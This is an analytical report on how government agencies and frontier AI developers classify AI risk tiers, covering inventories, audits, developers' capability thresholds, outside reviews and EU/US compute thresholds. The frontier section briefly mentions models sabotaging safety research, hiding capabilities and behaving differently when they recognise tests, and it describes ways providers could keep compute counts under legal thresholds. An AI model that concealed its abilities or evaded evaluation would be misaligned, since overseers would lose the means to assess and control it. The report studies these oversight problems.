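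The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total.

Agencies put another 110 uses in a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* confirms that these are separate from the 445 uses rated high-impact. Agencies therefore exempted about one presumed high-impact use for every four they rated high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

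Wirtschafter calls this definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thinks it may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. The definition has much the same weakness as New York's rule on how much a hiring score counts. Suppose software ranks 1,000 tips about possible crimes and investigators read the top 100. The investigators' judgement is the principal basis for each case they open, but the ranking is the only reason nobody read the other 900. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision process, which is easier to answer. That test would cover many more systems, including some that hardly affect the outcome.

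Comparing successive inventories shows the effect of the wording. In 2024 the equivalent category also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those in the stricter category stayed there, while 32 moved out. For over half of the 32, the agency cited the "principal basis" test. They included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that triages threats at FBI field offices. Eight uses moved into the stricter category. Most of the 32 removals may be correct under the new definition. If so, the government lowered the tier by changing the rule, and the agencies only applied it.

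The U.S. Office of Personnel Management says AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU is much stricter about such software.

Some agencies report very few high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed two out of nearly 450, though FedScoop notes that the inventory does not show whether any rating was wrong. NASA listed one out of 425. It explained that most of its AI is still in research, and that three uses it had flagged as potentially high-impact did not meet the criteria after a full assessment. Such a low count is plausible for NASA because it mostly runs experiments, but it is harder to believe for HHS, which pays for medical care.

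### New ratings at the compliance deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact uses or stop using them. Several changed their ratings around that date. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was not high-impact after all, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

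The new ratings may be right, even though their timing looks suspicious. Copilot is a general office assistant, and a laboratory that uses it to draft emails was probably wrong to call it high-impact. A deadline gives an agency a reason to recheck ratings that it previously had no need to get right. But it also leads agencies to review high ratings, which will soon create more work for them, much more carefully than low ones.

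An agency can also avoid the duties by changing a system's status. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 such uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Homeland Security, months late, also reversed some deployment statuses, FedScoop reports. If the agencies stopped using these systems, the deadline worked as intended, but the inventory alone is not enough to confirm that they did.

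Agencies have a more open way to avoid an impractical duty. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Few agencies have granted waivers, and missing paperwork has been more common. In the inventory that Brookings analysed, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards.

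Outside checks of individual ratings are rare. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory. The inspector general believed it was high-impact because it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, but the agency's managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted a recommendation to identify high-impact uses better. The dispute came to light only because an auditor looked beyond the inventory, though one case is not enough to estimate how often ratings are wrong.

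### The Dutch audit

Dutch government organisations have used or trialled some AI systems without assessing their risks. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 287 were in use or on trial. They had assessed the risks of 132 of these 287 (46%) and had not assessed 81 (28%). For the other 74 (26%), they did not know whether they had. The often repeated finding that over half the systems had no risk assessment combines the last two groups.

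The organisations also estimated each system's tier under the EU's AI Act. They rated 155 of the 287 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not rate 42. A third of the systems they rated high-risk had no risk assessment.

The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) concludes that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. The auditors inferred this from the rules. They relied on what organisations reported and did not check any of the ratings, so they could not show that anyone had acted on the incentive.

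The auditors found better evidence of confusion. Three organisations had fingerprint-comparison software, which one rated minimal risk, another limited and the third high. The auditors point out that the organisations may have used it for different purposes, which would justify different tiers. Another organisation had provisionally rated simple AI as minimal risk and advanced image and text processing as limited. These ratings were based partly on the systems' technology instead of their use, and the organisation expected some of them to change.

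Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register, so outsiders could see little of this. Many did not have to be registered, but in August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### Misclassification without a profit motive

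None of these agencies earns a profit by choosing a lower tier, so lost sales cannot explain their mistakes. But the duties take up staff time, so an agency can still save work by avoiding them. One Dutch organisation complained that its developers spent so much time on accountability tasks instead of developing AI that the effect could be paralysing. Agencies may also be under political pressure to adopt AI quickly, as they are in the United States.

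Poor records are a simpler explanation, since an agency that does not know which systems it has cannot rate them correctly. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although inventory requirements had been in development since 2020. Its officials told the congressional watchdog GAO (2026) that they could not determine why earlier inventories were missing, and cited staff turnover and a lack of documentation.

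Purchased software makes it harder for agencies to rate their own AI. Organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current Dutch systems, and one organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that it could now easily acquire AI without realising it, because so many ordinary IT products contain some. Its staff could then unintentionally fail to disclose a high-risk system.

The evidence that agencies were confused and kept poor records is more direct than the evidence that they deliberately under-classified their systems, which is mainly incentives and suspicious timing. This may be partly because auditors asked the officials themselves, who would more readily admit to losing a file than to choosing a convenient rating.

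## Frontier developers judging their own models' dangerous capabilities

The companies that build the most capable AI models write the definitions they use to rate their own models, whereas a government department that rates its own AI at least works from a definition someone else wrote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Each company tests its own models and decides whether they have reached a threshold.

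A model's capabilities are harder to classify than its uses. The provider of a hiring tool knows before selling it that employers will use it for hiring, but a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and the tests may miss some capabilities.

### Three policies and who signs off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has thresholds for four dangers:

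- a model that can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind (CB-1 in Anthropic's shorthand)
- a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon (CB-2)
- a model with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it

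Anthropic's list of thresholds leaves out cyberattacks, an omission the blogger thezvi calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold, so a model that was dangerous only for its hacking skills could cross a threshold at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, much as the same granite mine fell into different classes in two Brazilian states. Even without a threshold, Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and limits who can use the strongest models.

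OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

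Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added a second type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

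OpenAI's arrangement is similar. According to OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises senior management on whether the model is safe enough to release. Management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes most of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

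### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version sets out the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. It separately recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

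Anthropic argues that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

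Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

Dropping the promise to pause affects how honestly Anthropic can be expected to rate its models. A developer gains more by under-classifying a model when the higher tier costs more. A pause could cost a frontier developer months of sales, so the promise gave Anthropic a strong motive to find that its models fell short of the next level. Without it, the company loses less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. But much of the cost of any tier comes from the protections it requires, so dropping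 the promise also removed protection.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model was capable of this.

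The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time pushed the company towards this result. Anthropic could release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so it needed evidence to use the lower tier, and any serious doubt put the model in the higher one. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers a system's score.

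The ASL-3 safeguards include software classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and tighter security against theft. They cost money and irritate some legitimate users, but they left Anthropic free to sell the model. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The distinction is sensible, but the change made the higher tier cheaper to meet shortly before the company used it.

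Nobody can say whether Opus 4 belonged in the higher tier, since Anthropic did not claim to know. The rating also did not guarantee that the safeguards worked. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duties that follow a rating

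OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High but predicted that its models would soon reach it. Fortune (2026) reported that, at release, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users have the new model for everyday programming, but held back full automated access and reserved the riskier uses for vetted security professionals.

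Five days later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. The company's framework also calls for safeguards to stop a model with high cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI did not believe that this model had such autonomy. There is some logic to the requirement, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But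 OpenAI introduced the model in the same report as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use. The two descriptions may be compatible, depending on what counts as "long", which OpenAI decided itself.

The dispute matters legally because SB 53, a California law, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company that ignores a safety policy it wrote itself may therefore be breaking the law. Fortune reported an allegation by a campaign group, not a finding by the state, so its report does not establish a violation.

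SB 53 is a weak deterrent by itself, since the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If the disputed safeguards would have cost $10 million (an illustrative figure), skipping them would be cheaper on average unless the chance of a penalty exceeded 91%. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. The law may also encourage vague policies, because precise promises are easier to break. Anthropic and OpenAI now address legal requirements in separate documents, which may leave their more ambitious promises outside what a state can enforce.

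When OpenAI and Anthropic were unsure how capable a model was, both chose the stricter tier. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which duties came with that tier, so an auditor who checked only the rating would have found nothing wrong. Rating a model High is less of a burden for a developer that can decide afterwards which of the High safeguards apply.

### How much a cautious rating proves

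These decisions are good evidence against the view that a developer will always choose the lowest tier it can defend. OpenAI also treated both of its coding models as High for biology. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but published the sort of sabotage risk report it would have required if the model had. The company had promised such reports for its future frontier models because it was finding it too hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

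But all of these precautions left the developer free to sell its product. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents affects few customers, and a High rating for cybersecurity even signals to buyers that the model is good at technical work. The decisions show that developers will over-classify when the higher tier does little harm to sales. But they leave open whether developers would still do so if it meant delaying a model by six months, and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment suggests that the company doubted it could accept such a delay.

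Outsiders are also much more likely to hear about ratings that are too high than ratings that are too low. A company that rates a model higher than the evidence requires will usually say so, while one that rates a model too low either hasn't noticed or has reason to keep quiet. New York's published hiring audits looked good for much the same reason. Without independent tests of a developer's lower-rated models, nobody can estimate how often it rates dangerous models too low.

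### How Anthropic rated its models in 2026

Anthropic has become less certain of the ratings in its recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the CB-2 threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed the model well below its own engineers at AI research.

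Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ratings. It reasoned partly by comparison, applying an earlier model's safeguards because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. This saves effort, but if Anthropic rated Mythos 5 too low, it may have rated Opus 5 too low as well. Anthropic again found that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

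Anthropic put Opus 4 in the higher tier in 2025 because of uncertainty, but left the Mythos models in the lower tier in 2026 despite uncertainty about CB-2. Under the old rule, it would have had to show that Mythos 5 was far from the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its calling the judgement unclear. The burden of proof seems to have moved, though the practical difference may be small, because for CB-2 Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request.

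### Where judgement enters the tests

A model may do worse on a test than it could have done with better instructions. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or letting it try a task several times and keeping the best result. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A tester who allowed one attempt would record a 20% success rate, but an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a good answer has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

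Anthropic thought it unlikely that weak elicitation had seriously distorted its results. But weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, so a tester in a hurry will tend to put a model in too low a tier without intending to. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Other tests have become too easy. Developers often use a test to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. For example, a model that fails easy research tasks cannot replace a researcher. But a model that passes may still be unable to do the hard tasks, so the test no longer shows whether it has reached the threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had reached this point by August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty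 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as capabilities "getting harder to measure".

Developers rely on opinion when tests fail. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the models and cited the results as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of ten people, that would shift the result by ten percentage points.

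METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of evidence outside the original report, including METR's own tests and the absence of any report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. An outside reviewer therefore has to check the developer's reasoning as well as its rating.

Anthropic used to name some of its tests in advance but stopped in 2024. It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or turn out stricter than the threshold they were meant to represent, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are plausible, but a developer that chooses its tests later can choose them knowing roughly how its model will perform.

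### Thresholds that move

Developers of English solar farms could change only the size of the farm. An AI developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic has revised the one for AI research repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it in two: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
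| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and described the acceleration test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

Under the July change, Anthropic does not count cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI improvement starts to drive further improvement.

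That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic chose the narrower answer to an open question when its models were close to the threshold. The new reading took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report. The company also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and soon afterwards called its judgement on that threshold unclear.

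The timing of the changes alone does not show bad faith. Developers wrote these thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and they notice the ambiguities when they have to apply the thresholds to a real model. Anthropic keeps a public list of changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on both revised thresholds. A developer that wanted to hide the changes would not do this. But a developer that discloses its changes still has a conflict of interest, because the thresholds apply to its own models. A regulator would not normally let an applicant redefine a threshold's terms during the application.

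### A speed-up of 1.97

Outside reviewers have examined the AI research threshold more closely than any other. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the second criterion, progress must be twice as fast as expected and twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

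"Twice the pace" means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In the published version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it still found a true figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at exactly double, a difference too small to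 measure reliably.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, disagreed, concluding from METR's later findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the private report.

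METR found that the public report sounded more certain than the private one. The estimate was 1.97 against a limit of 2, so "about two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR took its figure from Anthropic's own data, so the case only superficially resembles that of the Gujarat auditors, who recorded false pollution readings just under the legal maximum.

Anthropic changed its position in November. In a stock market filing on 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review three days later. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because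 this route to the threshold concerns the pace of improvement across models, and Anthropic's policy lets it count expected as well as observed progress.

Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is cautious, and it makes sense when measurements arrive only after the research they describe. However, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those pages would have missed the declaration. The choice of document may be significant because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks expensive lawsuits, while its safety policy is largely voluntary. Anthropic therefore had more to lose by disclosing this late in the filing than in its policy documents. METR's review may also have influenced the decision, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

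### The terms of outside review

METR's reviews are this field's closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but Anthropic controls more of the process than the Gujarat plants did after the reform, because it decides whom to invite and what to show them. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. It worked unpaid, which removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

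Other reviews had similar terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. An unused veto can still affect what outsiders learn, because reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism, and readers cannot tell whether a missing review was never written or never released.

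Redaction has been a bigger problem in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a public account of how to accelerate AI research could be dangerous. Readers therefore have to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

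Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold, and Anthropic's own officers or overseers decide whether the redactions are that extensive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and Anthropic commissioned METR's reviews of the August report although it had not declared the threshold met. But a developer that rates its model too low can avoid the mandatory review most likely to reveal the mistake. Canada likewise exempts its lowest-rated systems from peer review. Anthropic's November announcement has not clearly settled the matter, because the company says it has met the threshold on the basis of future models, while the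 latest model it has rated falls short.

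## Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

Anthropic needed benchmarks, staff surveys and confidential data to judge whether its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and was still unsure. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York wanted a test that takes much less judgement, so they chose training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

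### Why lawmakers count operations

A list of high-risk uses works badly for a general-purpose model, because customers can adapt the model to almost anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute partly because a list of dangerous abilities would be hard to write and harder to apply. Many developers have to work out whether the rules cover them, so the criterion must be simple to check. Training compute is usually proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, and larger models trained on more data tend to be more capable.

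Developers can also estimate training compute before the model exists, because they have to reserve chips before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once they have a model. Careless testing can make a model look weaker than it is, but it doesn't affect the count of operations used in training.

The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with ten times as much compute would still not be general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech. Classifying a model therefore still requires some judgement, mostly about exceptions.

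### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Effect of exceeding it | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
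| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In the EU, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

A provider has to estimate a model's compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the figure and showing its calculation. If the estimate is lower, the provider files nothing but must monitor the model's compute throughout its life, in case later training takes the total over the threshold.

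The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must supply the evidence and meet the stricter duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have already made the model safe. Canada's questionnaire is less strict because it lets a department lower a system's level by adding safeguards. The Commission can reverse an exemption that it granted on the basis of misleading information.

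The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Providers that fail to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

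The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in its *Article 52*. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot see which providers have notified it. The AI Office does seem to know which providers belong in the stricter tier. Its first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August, included extra questions for those providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents companies in such matters.

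The American thresholds are ten times higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law counts the computing used in both the original training and later fine-tuning or modification. New York copied this approach. Its original law had instead defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment replaced those figures with California's revenue test, which includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid the test by training its models in a small subsidiary.

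The same amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A developer has the heaviest American duties only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up with revenue of $200 million could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have only the basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report. A company with revenue of $50 billion could train one with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and be outside both laws. The revenue test protects small firms from costs they may not be able to afford, but a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

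### Estimating a model's compute

For a standard large language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is an approximation. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

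Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. The boundary is at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and nobody would expect a model to become noticeably more dangerous there. To reach the American threshold with that many tokens, the model would need ten times as many parameters.

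Training a small model can take more compute than training a large one if the small model is trained on more data. One of the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula assumes that every parameter helps process every token, but many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 1 trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

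A provider can instead calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips for 24 days, and each can perform 989 trillion operations a second. The total is about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips achieve 50% of their maximum speed, and about 9.2 × 10²⁴ if they achieve 45%. Before training, the provider can only forecast this share, and a slightly pessimistic forecast keeps the estimate below the threshold.

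The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The allowance is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes it hard to tell an honest error near the threshold from a deliberate underestimate.

### What counts towards the EU total

A provider must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission's examples make this rule more precise.

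| Compute used for | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later training by the same provider | Yes |
| Other models merged into the final one | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider rejects | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
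| Failed experiments whose results the provider discards | No |

These rules prevent the simplest form of splitting. A provider that divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into two stages of 6 × 10²⁴ must add them together, because everything it does after the start of the main training run belongs to the same model. There is no time limit, unlike in Ireland's old forestry rules, which stopped counting earlier planting after three years. Switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the total either, since every operation counts equally.

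Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generated, leaves more room for dispute. Suppose 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example are synthetic, and the provider selected them from 10 trillion tokens written by a model with 200 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the provider must add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵. But if the provider put all 10 trillion tokens online, it could leave out that compute and stay at 9 × 10²⁴ for an identical model. The Commission made this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

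How to count the compute used for rejected data is also open to argument. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, but it counts none if it calls the whole batch a failed experiment and discards it. Only the provider's own records would show whether it used anything from the batch.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have this model write 1 trillion tokens of private training text, and 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a 50-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens that include the new text. The small model's official total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, even though the small model may have learned much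 of what the larger one can do, and the larger one took twelve times the threshold to train.

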